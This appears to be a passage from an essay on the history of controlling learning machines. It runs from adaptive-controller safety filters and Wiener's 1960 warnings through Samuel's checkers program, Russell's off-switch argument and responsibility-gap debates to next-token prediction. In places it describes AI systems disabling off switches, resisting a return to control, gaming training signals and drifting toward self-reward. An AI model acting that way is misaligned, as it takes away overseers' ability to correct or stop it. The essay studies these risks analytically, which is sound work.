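More recent work on safe learning often restricts a learner's actions without modifying the learner. Suppose a trained program that is too complicated to analyse now chooses u in the example. The actuator can deliver any value from −3 to 3, and engineers want x to stay between −2 and 2. At x = 2, dx/dt is 2a + u, so x cannot rise if u is −2a or lower. If the engineers are sure that a is at most 1.5, u = −3 is always enough to keep x from rising above 2.

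They can therefore put a "safety filter" between the program and the actuator. The filter passes on the program's choices while x is well inside the range, and near either edge it replaces them with full control back toward the middle. Without delays or wind, x stays in range whatever the program has learned, even if the program is a robot's controller that changes with practice. But if a turns out to be 1.8, a push of −3 cannot stop a drift of 3.6, and the guarantee fails. Some methods estimate a from data as they run and widen the permitted range only as far as the data justify. This brings back Feldbaum's problem, because the system has to gather those data without leaving the range already established as safe.

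### Why people could still govern these machines

The MH-96 changed only three numbers, its gains for pitch, roll and yaw. Barshi and colleagues could plot all three for the whole of Adams's last flight, and the graph shows how the machine had adjusted itself by 10:34. A bound on k also makes sense for such a machine, because an engineer knows what the gain does and can calculate when it is too high.

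The structure also stayed fixed. The X-15's final oscillation had puzzled people for decades, but engineers could explain it with describing function analysis, a pencil-and-paper technique from the early twentieth century. Jeb Orr, who worked on NASA's review, said designers relying only on simulation might have missed it. So the oscillation was foreseeable in principle, like the failures at Knight and Boeing.

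Engineers specified the goal. For the MH-96, it was a response with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller could fail to reach that goal, but it could not acquire another. Its flaw was that it used a small oscillation as a proxy for stability, and other signals could hide that oscillation. This is the same kind of mistake as MCAS relying on one sensor.

None of this helped Adams in his last 17 seconds. The MH-96 could change its gain faster than he could work out what was happening, and he had to remember to switch it off while overloaded. In this case, adaptive control was no easier to correct in time than Knight's router, which did not adapt.

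Engineers began using neural networks in adaptive controllers in the 1990s. The advantages start to disappear with these controllers, because a bound on one weight is of little use when nobody knows what that weight does. The safety filter is less affected because its calculation is based on the aircraft and the limits of its actuator. However, it requires that engineers understand the physics of the plant and can express the danger as a range of x.

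## What did Norbert Wiener warn about?

The engineers who built the MH-96 knew what each of its three gains did. In December 1959, Norbert Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago about machines whose makers were losing that kind of knowledge. *Science* published a version the following May as "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". Much of the paper is about checkers.

Wiener entirely rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, though Arthur Samuel defended a version of it in his reply. Many took this belief to mean that a machine always stays under the control of its makers, who can step in or change its instructions whenever they like. They therefore dismissed the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

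### Why understanding comes too late

Wiener argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limits, which makes them both effective and dangerous. A machine no more intelligent than a person can still outdo people at a task because it works faster and more precisely. Learning adds to this advantage. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, the checkers programs of the day could beat the people who had written them, and players found them original both in their tactics and in how they weighted their strategy.

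Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only years or generations after it has finished its task. The MH-96's final oscillation, which puzzled people for decades, is a good example. Wiener compared such late understanding to a driver reacting to a wall after the car has hit it. He concluded that people's understanding of a machine has to develop in step with its performance to prevent a disaster.

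If people's understanding falls behind, they can influence the outcome only before they start the machine, mainly by choosing its purpose. This reasoning underlies the paper's best-known sentence, which concerns machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the data to interfere efficiently. Wiener wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

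Wiener's warning is that a machine's purpose has to be right from the start if people cannot step in before the harm is done and cannot undo it afterwards. Without that condition, the warning does not apply. Someone who sets a thermostat too high can turn the dial back, so the first setting does not have to be perfect. People can therefore stay safe either by giving the machine the right purpose or by keeping the ability to intervene in time.

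### Ataxia, the broom and the bottles

To be able to intervene, people need timely information about a machine as well as an off switch. Wiener compared the problem with locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand up because they get no reliable signals about the position of their body. People in charge of a fast machine may likewise be able to turn it off but not know that they should until it is too late. Knight Capital's staff were in a similar position when they could not trace the source of their unwanted shares.

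In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, the boy enchants a broom to fetch water, and it floods the house. He knows something is wrong but doesn't know the spell that would stop the broom. His master comes home in time to save him. Wiener pointed out that if the boy had had to look up the spell in his master's library, he might have drowned first. So people need to recognize a problem and know what to do about it in time to act.

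The bottle factory is a less obvious case of the time-scale problem. Its owner has programmed it for maximum productivity, and a mountain of unsaleable bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The harm builds up over months, but he still finds out too late that nobody is buying the bottles. Wiener said that such problems arise whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. He applied this to science, which develops so slowly that a scientist sees only a small part of the process and has to keep checking whether it still serves the ends he cares about. The time-scale gap is therefore between a harm and people's knowledge of it, so a slow machine can have one too.

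### The ladder of logical types

Wiener also argued that whether a machine can outgrow its programmer's understanding depends on what the machine can revise. The simplest type of game-playing program scores each legal move on a few factors, multiplies each score by a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest total. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion, he gave sample weights of 9 for command of the board, 4 for mobility and 4 for the number of pieces. If one move scores 2, 1 and 0 on these factors and another scores 1, 1 and 3, the totals are 22 and 25, so the program plays the second move every time the position comes up. An opponent who finds a trick that beats this program can use it forever.

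A program of the next type keeps a record of its games. Now and then it stops playing to work out which weights would have fitted its wins better than its losses. If it moves to Wiener's alternative weights of 10, 3 and 2, the totals become 23 and 19, and it plays the first move instead. Anyone can still read the weights, but to explain them, a person would have to go back through the games.

According to Wiener, good human players work at more levels. They choose a move, then a strategy, then the considerations that ought to decide the strategy, and then how far back in the record to look, since old games become less relevant as chess theory develops. He compared these levels with the logical types of the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who put classes, classes of classes, and so on at separate levels. Each higher level requires studying a longer past. There is no top level, and he thought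 it futile to look for a policy that was best at all of them.

By 1960 engineers had built successful machines of the lowest type and were beginning to build machines of the second. Wiener thought the brain was far better at the higher levels because it was a self-organising system that relied on "its capacity to modify itself into a new machine". He thus considered the ability to rewrite oneself, which many people now fear in AI, a human advantage. But he saw no specific foreseeable limit to the level that machines could reach. He expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time at least, though that level might keep moving up.

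By 1964 Wiener was using nearly the same words about machines. He wrote that a program that adjusts its weights "will continually transform itself into a different machine". But the program changes the numbers in its scoring rule, not the procedure that adjusts them, so it is only on the second rung of the ladder.

Even at the second rung, the designer and operator no longer understand many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions, so they lose some of their ability to foresee harm outside the game. The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes a similar complaint about today's neural networks in Edge's *Possible Minds*, a collection of essays responding to Wiener. He says deep learning gives the right results most of the time, but when it fails, nobody knows what went wrong or what to fix. By contrast, after the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's engineers could list three faults and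 repair each one.

### Genies and clever slaves

Wiener worried most about war. He thought that people would probably use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, which have rules for victory. Wiener warned that if those rules differ from what a country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

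Wiener found the same pattern in old stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a talisman that grants wishes to ask for £200. His son is soon killed by factory machinery, and the son's employer gives the father £200 as consolation. The wish came true as worded, but the father had left out a condition that any human helper would have assumed.

Wiener gave a different kind of warning by comparing machines to slaves. Slave owners want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help with their tasks and subservient, but Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He thought a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have ended up running his master's affairs. As machines operate at a higher level, he argued, the machine dominance that Butler foresaw comes nearer.

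I think this is the weaker argument. The philosopher had purposes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener did not say where a machine would get any. The comparison also conflicts with the fairy tales, because the monkey's paw is dangerous when it grants exactly what its owner asked for, while the slave is dangerous when he does what he thinks best. Wiener needed both ideas, but in 1960 he did not explain how they fit together.

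### From the 1949 essay to the 1954 book

In 1949 Norbert Wiener wrote an essay for the *New York Times* on what an age of machines would be like. *Norbert Wiener* (2013), a note by dusan on the website Monoskop, reports that the newspaper never printed it and that a researcher found it in MIT's archives in 2012. In a passage that Vice reproduced, Wiener wrote that each degree of independence people give a machine that learns from experience is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". He compared such machines to a genie that would not willingly go back into the bottle.

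Wiener gave a clearer account in the 1954 revision of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, where he divided decision-making machines into two types. A machine that cannot learn is like the monkey's paw because it is completely literal-minded, so people should examine the laws by which it acts before they let it decide anything. A machine that can learn is like the genie, and need not make the decisions its owners would have made or would accept. He warned that anyone who hands responsibility to either type is recklessly abandoning it.

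Wiener also suggested that engineers could make a feature of a learning machine's behaviour either a "preference", which experience may alter, or a "constraint", which it may not. A chess program that has the rules of chess as constraints can learn any tactics and will still play chess. Without those constraints, it may change "without notice" into a machine that does something else. Constraints resemble the bounds that engineers later put on adaptive controllers. Wiener added that the wrong opponents could ruin a good chess program in training, much as bad riders ruin a horse, so designers also have to choose its experience carefully.

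In this book, though, the main danger comes from people. Wiener quoted at length from a review of *Cybernetics* by a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, who imagined a *machine à gouverner* that would predict and manage whole populations. Wiener thought such a machine far too crude to take control of humanity on its own. He feared that a small group might use it to control everyone else, or that politicians might govern as mechanically as if a machine had designed their methods. He wrote that Americans had plenty of know-how but little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He counted bureaucracies, armies and corporations as machines too, because an organisation that uses people as cogs will also give bad answers to badly chosen questions.

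*Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever*, by the physicist Seth Lloyd (2019), calls the book "remarkably prescient" and also "remarkably wrong". Some of its reassurances have aged badly. Wiener said that people were safe so far because machines could not yet take account of the vast range of possibilities in human life. In 1964 he still thought that a computer would have to reject the material of poems and novels as formless. Those remarks were reasonable at the time, but they described the weakness of early computers, which gave no lasting protection.

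### The last warnings

In February 1964, a few weeks before he died, Wiener gave an interview that U.S. News & World Report published as *Machines Smarter Than Men?* Asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger and that it came from intellectual laziness. He said people worshipped gadgets and wanted to leave decisions to them, and that if humans were less smart than their machines, the result would be suicide rather than murder. He estimated that people were using computers intelligently in about 10 per cent of cases, because knowing what to give the machine takes intelligence.

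Wiener repeated that the criterion of victory in nuclear war must be what people really want, not a formalisation of it. Nobody was an expert in atomic war, because nobody had experienced one, so any programmer would have to make up the test of success. He wanted a system that showed people what would happen if they pushed the button under many different circumstances, and when not to push it, instead of one that showed them when to push it. That would leave the decision with people, which matters more than the choice of criterion if the criterion is likely to be wrong.

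*God and Golem, Inc.* explains more fully why a stated purpose can go wrong. Wiener defined learning as a system adjusting how it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones, so that its performance improves by some criterion of merit. This requires a clear criterion, such as winning at checkers, which even a child can recognize. The croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland* has no such criterion because the Queen keeps changing the rules, so nobody could learn to play it well.

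Wiener now described learning machines as literal-minded, as he had described machines that cannot learn in 1954. The two descriptions are compatible if they apply to different things. A learning machine can take the test of success literally and still choose means that nobody expected. This also partly reconciles the monkey's paw with the genie.

Wiener pointed out that most human projects do not depend on a perfect first instruction. People aim at something, see how the early steps turn out and change course, so "the feedback goes through us". This protection disappears if the feedback is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric sensors unless it had a handle that let him take over.

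Engineers had another protection in "failsafe" design, which makes a device fail harmlessly. If a pump has to break down, for example, it should empty itself rather than explode. Wiener accepted this for dangers that people already understood, but he thought it had very little value against unrecognised dangers and was not a sufficient precaution by itself.

He suggested keeping a person in the process where people cannot write down the criterion, as in translation. One machine could translate an English text into Danish and another translate it back, to test whether an English reader recognised the original. But he doubted that linguists could produce a complete set of rules for judging the result. He proposed instead that an expert translator correct the machine, as a schoolteacher corrects pupils, until it needed only occasional further correction. He expected medical diagnosis to need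 the same human correction, because a machine with a closed and permanent policy would sooner or later cause many deaths.

### Machines that copy themselves

Two chapters of the book describe how a machine could reproduce. Wiener treated a machine as a device that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a copy as anything that responds in the same way, whatever it looks like. He assumed that engineers could imitate any machine by adding together the outputs of standard devices, W₁, W₂ and so on, in different amounts. Copying an unknown machine B then means finding the right amounts.

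To do this, one feeds the same random electrical noise into B and a standard device, multiplies their outputs, and averages the product over time. Engineers choose the standard devices so that this average is 1 when a device is tested against itself and 0 when it is tested against any other. If B behaves like 3W₁ − 2W₂, the test with W₁ gives 3 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 3 and the test with W₂ gives −2, which are the amounts of W₁ and W₂ needed to reproduce B. The apparatus can use these readings to set its own dials, copying B's behaviour into a blank machine without a person doing the calculation.

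Copies of a machine can themselves be copied, and small copying errors carry over to later copies. Wiener concluded that machines could have heredity and variation, the basis for a kind of evolution by natural selection. He regarded evolution as learning by a species, parallel to the learning of an individual.

Wiener offered this as an existence proof, and it falls far short of a machine that improves itself. The variations are accidents, someone has to supply the blank machines, and he said almost nothing about what would select the better copies. More surprisingly, he drew no warning about control from it. The next chapter is about sorcery, by which he meant the use of great powers for personal profit or nuclear war, and the wrongdoers in it are people, not machines. He also thought the computers of 1964 were "very nearly incapable of programming themselves".

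### Stuart Russell's Wiener

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has done much to revive Wiener's 1960 paper. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) describes a "standard model" of AI in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Control theory, economics and statistics use the same pattern. He credits Wiener with pointing out the model's drawback, which Russell calls the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

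Russell offers modern versions of the fairy tales. In one, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more medical trials. In another, they ask such a system to make the oceans less acidic, and it does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. His real-world example is social media, where algorithms built to maximise clicks did so partly by changing users' opinions, because people with more extreme views are more predictable.

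Russell quotes Wiener's famous sentence with an ellipsis in place of the reason people cannot interfere, which was that the action is too fast and irrevocable. Elsewhere in the book, Russell gives a different reason. A machine that has to fetch coffee cannot do it if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would disable its off switch. The same reasoning applies to almost any objective.

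These two reasons lead to different remedies. If people fail to intervene because they don't know enough in time, better instruments, slower machines and a handle in the car would help. These would help much less against a machine that has worked out that the handle threatens its task. Russell therefore proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want, and so have a reason to ask permission and accept correction. The 1949 genie that refuses to go back into its bottle resembles Russell's worry, but Wiener never explained why a machine would resist.

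Russell also says that by 1960 Wiener had identified the impossibility of defining true human purposes correctly and completely. The paper does not go that far, since Wiener tells people to be quite sure of the purpose but does not say that this is impossible. The 1964 discussion of translation supports Russell's claim better. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell more cautiously describes specifying objectives as difficult.

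Other readers emphasize speed. In *Toward Ethical AIED*, Porayska-Pomsta and Holmes (2022), who study AI in education, quote the sentence including its reason. They take from it that machines keep getting faster and more accurate while human abilities stay much the same, and they think the warning has been largely ignored. Their reading is closer to the 1960 text, while Russell's applies to a kind of machine that Wiener barely considered.

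### Which warnings need a learning machine?

Most of Wiener's warnings need less than the paper's subtitle, about machines that learn, would suggest.

| Warning | Example | What the machine must be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People understand too late to step in | The driver and the wall | Do harm faster than people find out about it |
| People could stop the machine but do not know when | Ataxia | The same |
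| The machine achieves its stated purpose and nothing else | The bottle factory | Follow instructions |
| Its makers cannot follow how it chooses | The checkers program that beat its author | Learn |
| It does well in practice games that differ from reality | The war won on points | Learn |
| It turns to a different task unnoticed | The chess program without fixed rules | Learn |

Knight's router and MCAS are enough to establish the first three points, since neither system learned. Wiener was describing automation in general there, and Bainbridge found similar problems in ordinary industrial plants two decades later.

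Learning makes the third warning more serious. The person who writes a fixed program has some chance of noticing a step that would sacrifice the country. A learning program is given the test of victory and finds the steps itself. It may try far more policies than any programmer would think of, so it is more likely to find one that meets the wording of the test but defeats its point. The war game therefore has the old problem of a badly stated purpose and the new problem of a plan that nobody has read.

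None of Wiener's warnings strictly requires a machine that rewrites its own learning procedure. His ladder of logical types comes closest, because a machine that chose its own considerations, or decided how much of the past to take into account, would be revising how it learns. Wiener expected people to build machines ever higher on the ladder, but in these texts he did not consider a machine that climbs it unaided or one that designs a better successor.

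In Wiener's examples, people also always state the test of success, and the fault lies in what they wrote or forgot to write. He did not ask whether training could leave a machine with a different goal even if the stated one was right. He said little about testing. He insisted that people must repeatedly reconsider a machine's policy as circumstances change, and his chess program that changes its task without notice is an early example of a machine that no longer matches its test results. But he never explained how its owners would discover the change.

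## Does a learning machine do only what its programmers put in?

Wiener's main example of a machine that outgrows its makers was a checkers program. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the leading one of the time, denied that it had outgrown him in any way that should worry people. To judge between them, it helps to know what Samuel gave the program and what it learned from practice.

### How the checkers program learned

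In the *IBM Journal* in July 1959, Samuel estimated that a complete analysis of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. A machine that considered three choices every billionth of a second would need 10²¹ centuries. His program therefore normally looked only three moves ahead, or up to 20 when captures were pending. It scored the final positions, then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. It picked the move with the best score under that assumption.

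The score was a weighted sum of features, as in the game-playing programs that Wiener described. Samuel himself fixed the most important feature, the advantage in pieces, and counted a king as one and a half ordinary pieces. He also listed 38 other features of a position. The program used 16 at a time, adjusted their weights, and replaced the ones that seemed useless with others from the list.

Nobody told the program which moves were good. It compared the score it had given a position with the score that a search from its next turn produced. A search that reaches further into the game should be more reliable, so Samuel treated any sizeable difference as an error in the earlier score. For each feature, the program kept a number C between −1 and 1, which recorded how reliably the feature had pointed in the direction of the correction. After a move, it replaced C with

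C + (s − C)/N,

where s is 1 if the feature had pointed the right way and −1 if it had pointed the wrong way. N started at 16 and grew to 256 with use, so later moves changed C less.

Suppose the program scores a position as good, but the search from its next turn shows the position was worse than it looked, although neither side has won a piece. Mobility had counted in the position's favour and control of the centre against it. If mobility has the highest C of any feature, 0.52, and N is 16, its C falls to 0.52 − 1.52/16 = 0.425. The C for control of the centre rises from 0.20 to 0.20 + 0.80/16 = 0.25.

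The program then turns these numbers into weights. It gives the top feature a fixed maximum weight, say 32. For every other feature, it divides the top C by that feature's C, rounds down, and halves the maximum that many times. Before the disappointing move, the ratio for control of the centre was 0.52/0.20, or 2.6, so its weight was 8. After that one move, the ratio is 0.425/0.25, or 1.7, and the weight doubles to 16.

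The program did much of its practice by playing against itself, as two players called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's heaviest weight to zero to get it unstuck.

Samuel reported that in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, his checkers program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. Learning was unstable at first. During the first 28 games, at least 20 different features held the top weight, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel traced some early swings to a score that was out of date by one correction, and compared them to the instability that a long delay causes in a feedback loop. After he slowed the replacement of features and made several other repairs, learning became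 much steadier. The program was still only a better-than-average player, and after 28 games it had not learned to win an endgame with two kings against one in a double corner.

### "Nothing comes out which has not been put in"

In his reply to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from an occasional malfunction (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

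Samuel's own checkers program shows what a subsidiary intention might be. If it starts playing for control of the centre of the board after a few hours of practice, nobody programmed that tactic directly. But Samuel gave it the goal of winning, and he wrote the rule by which practice raised the weight on the centre.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly two decades later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on an early paper by Wiener, "The Future of Automatic Machinery". In his drafts, Samuel (1981) praised this paper as level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's 1960 paper, which he said showed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought history had proved Wiener's fears largely unjustified, and that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer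 for human failings.

In the early paper, Wiener had said nearly what Samuel said later, that machines threatened people only as the embodiment of human stupidity, not through any independent will. Wiener's reason was that machines were far simpler than brains. Samuel admitted that this gap had narrowed a great deal by 1981 but called the conclusion "still valid", so the conclusion had to rest on his own argument about instructions.

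Other builders of early AI programs found that argument weak. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that reached its publisher five weeks after Samuel's reply appeared, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky agreed that a computer can in a sense do only what people tell it to do. But he denied that the programmer therefore fully knows what will happen, or has full responsibility and credit for it. A mathematician who writes down a set of axioms does not know all their consequences, and a programmer can likewise set up an evolving system without understanding its limits. Minsky also called the argument circular because it assumed that machines have no minds.

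Minsky's survey also contains a better objection to the idea of subsidiary intentions, though he didn't direct it at Samuel. He described a machine that learns which signals usually come before a reward and then rewards itself for producing them. Such a machine could learn long chains of steps without waiting for its trainer, but Minsky warned that its values might "drift to a non-adaptive condition". Even though the programmer specified both the original reward and the rule for deriving new ones, the machine can come to reward itself for things the programmer never intended.

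Herbert Simon had much higher hopes for machines than Samuel's remarks about instructions suggest. In 1957 he predicted that a program would be world chess champion within ten years. With Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, he also proposed that their General Problem Solver, which works by reducing the difference between the present state and the goal, should work on improving its own methods. Minsky thought this might be the first specific proposal of its kind.

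Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, gave Wiener less weight than Simon because Wiener was "not a leader in programmed Artificial Intelligence". Yet one of Papert's examples supports Wiener's side of the dispute with Samuel. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, imagined a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks. People watching it would soon find approximate descriptions of its rule but might never find the exact one. They would not find the rule in usable terms in the program either, because its instructions move numbers about and none of them mentions a cube with six visible edges. So people may have written every line of a program and still be unable to say what it counts as a cube.

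### Where the weights came from and who could predict them

Samuel was right that every weight followed from his instructions and the games the program played. Anyone with the program, the starting weights and a record of the opponents' moves could repeat the arithmetic and get the same numbers. This is a sound objection to the idea that a learning machine adds something no cause can explain. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, an article for *Fortune*, more carefully called a computer's conclusions the consequences of "the data and program fed into it". Including the data makes the claim more accurate but less reassuring, because a programmer may never look at most of the data, and in self-play the program produces it.

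The claim is false if it means that Samuel knew what the program would learn. He could not have listed the weights beforehand, or there would have been no point in making the program learn them. After 13 or 14 games of his second series of tests, training had shown that he had started many features with the wrong sign, and the program had reversed them.

The claim also fails if it means that a programmer would approve of whatever the machine does. Samuel pointed out that if someone reversed the sign on the piece advantage, his program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and would get better at this with practice. Like Knight Capital's router, it would be following its instructions perfectly.

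A footnote in the 1959 paper describes a less obvious way for the program to go wrong. Training rewarded the program for making its earlier and later scores agree, so it could have achieved perfect agreement by scoring every position according to the number of squares on the board, which never changes, and learned nothing about checkers. Samuel prevented this by forcing the program to include the piece advantage in every score. This fixed term worked like one of Wiener's constraints, but it protected the program only because Samuel had thought of the loophole.

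To control a machine, people need to know roughly what it will do before they install it, so that they can decide whether they want that. Knowing that its behaviour will follow from its code is useful mainly to whoever investigates an accident.

Samuel did have good control over his program, but his argument leaves out the reasons, all of which he could be sure of before the first practice game. Whatever weights the program learned, it could make only legal checkers moves, and the worst outcome was a lost game. He had written the whole list of features, he could read and plot the weights, and he could stop the learning or go back to an earlier version by hand.

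Samuel had also chosen a kind of learning machine for which this was possible. His 1959 paper describes two approaches. One trains a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, and he expected it to lead eventually to general-purpose learning machines. He chose the other because it was much more efficient, and it produced a system "designed to learn only certain specific things". Today's large neural networks are much closer to the approach he set aside. Even in board games, later self-play programs such as AlphaZero used no hand-written list of features. Samuel's confidence in 1960 that a machine's apparent intentions come from its programmer made more sense for a machine whose possible considerations he had listed himself.

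### The responsibility gap

If a programmer does not know what a learning machine will do, it may also be unfair to blame the programmer for what it does. Minsky made this connection in half a sentence, and Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) developed it into a general argument about "learning automata", his term for machines that change their own rules of action in use.

Matthias started from the principle that people deserve blame only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who was in control because it describes what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as described therefore accepts responsibility for the result. Someone who burns down the house with an ordinary candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer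 is.

In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini note that users would like a household robot's manual to guarantee certain behaviour under normal conditions. They add that the makers of a robot that learns may be unable to give that guarantee.

Matthias's best example is a group of elevators that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day the elevators leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the elevators had changed their own settings since installation. There may even be a proof that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but that would not predict what the elevators will do on a particular morning. Similarly, the proof for the adaptive controller guaranteed that the error would vanish but did not predict the final gain.

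He described the loss of control as gradual, with each programming method taking something more away from the programmer:

| Method | What the programmer loses |
| --- | --- |
| Programs that reason from written facts and rules | Knowledge of the order in which the steps run |
| Neural networks | The ability to read what the system has stored |
| Reinforcement learning during use | A finished system to check, and the expectation that it will make no errors |
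| Genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection | Authorship of the program itself |
| Agents that act out of their maker's sight | The chance to notice a fault and step in |

By the end of this progression, the programmer has gone from "coder" to "creator of software organisms". Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough control to deserve blame.

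Matthias overstates how much control programmers had over earlier machines. He wrote that a conventional programmer controls the machine "in every single detail" and can always find and fix its errors, but nobody at Knight Capital had that kind of control over its router. His own first example also involves a machine that doesn't learn. A technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Gaps in responsibility are therefore older than learning machines, although learning may make them more common.

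### Is there really a gap?

Many of Matthias's critics accept that learning machines are hard to predict but dispute his conclusion about blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject three common responses: that the problem is new and insoluble, that it is not a real problem, and that a new law or technical tool will solve it. They recommend designing the whole system of people and machines for "meaningful human control", so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and abilities.

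*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) takes the second view and calls the gap "a mirage". It argues that a system built only to optimise something cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate the system. This is close to Samuel's position and has a similar weakness, because showing that the machine cannot deserve blame does not show that any particular person does.

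A footnote by Matthias suggests a stronger reply. He allowed that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without properly advertising their dangers. Although the company could not have known that this executive would miss this meeting, it could have known that a system that learns by trial and error would sometimes strand people. People often blame others for taking a risk, as with drunk drivers, even if those who took it could not have known who would get hurt. Matthias answered that there may be no safe alternative to sell, because modern societies cannot do without learning machines. That is hard to believe of elevators, but more plausible for another of his examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist.

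Other critics think the difficulty is an old one. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that it reduces to the familiar problems of how to divide responsibility among many contributors and whether a group can be responsible as a group. The 737 MAX fits this view well, since managers, engineers and regulators each contributed to a failure that involved no machine learning. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, notes that philosophers find similar gaps in cases involving governments and companies.

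Some philosophers have proposed kinds of responsibility that do not require control over the past. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) mentions Tigard's forward-looking responsibility to put things right and Goetze's vicarious responsibility, which people bear because they are morally entangled with what the machine did. A company could use either idea to work out what it owes the stranded executive, but not to predict which floor its elevators will underserve next.

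The most useful reply for questions of control may come from Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*. They call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent and a distraction from "control gaps", in which an agent has less moral control over its actions than it ought to have. They suggest closing such gaps through moral agency for artificial agents, meaningful human control, safety engineering or social control. Moral agency for machines sounds remote, but human control and safety engineering continue work that engineers were doing long before machines learned. A regulator could check for a control gap before an accident, whereas the question of blame usually comes up afterwards.

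The debate over responsibility gaps has not settled. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes splitting it into a gap in knowledge and a misalignment of control. Meanwhile, the list of supposed gaps has grown. FAU's *Beyond Responsibility* workshop, held in Erlangen in April 2026, listed gaps in retribution, achievement and authorship, among others.

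AI agents have made the practical side of this question more pressing. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), no user, developer or deployer fully controls what an agent does, and the law cannot hold the agent responsible because it lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents that may have no human operator at all. It recommends finding ways to hold such an agent accountable, or else someone connected with it, "such as its owner if one can be found".

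## What changes when a system learns without labelled answers?

Whoever is responsible for a machine, whether owner, maker or regulator, needs some idea beforehand of what it can do. Samuel had this for his checkers program because he had written down everything it could take into account. The makers of a modern language model have no such list, largely because of how the model learns.

### Learning to predict the next word

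Developers start by splitting a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest collections run to more than 100 trillion tokens, according to Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. In training, the network takes in the start of a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Because the passage itself supplies the answer, researchers call this self-supervised learning. A number called the loss measures how badly the network predicted:

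L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave to the tokens that actually followed. Suppose three tokens in a row had probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30, or about 3.2, and most of it comes from the third token, which the network hardly expected. If training raises that token's probability to 0.4, the loss falls to about 1.8. After each batch of text, training shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

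Although the formula contains nothing about arithmetic or French, a network that can add will better predict what follows "347 + 288 =", and one that can translate will better predict a page that prints the same sentence in two languages. Training therefore favours weights that do these things, along with weights that memorise common passages. The skills a network learns depend on what people happened to write and on what a network of that size can pick up, without anyone deciding which to include.

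Users can then use these skills in ways the developers never tried. In few-shot prompting, a user types a few worked examples of a task and the model continues the pattern without further training. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that developers do not explicitly include such tasks in training, and that people probably don't know the full range of tasks a model can do this way.

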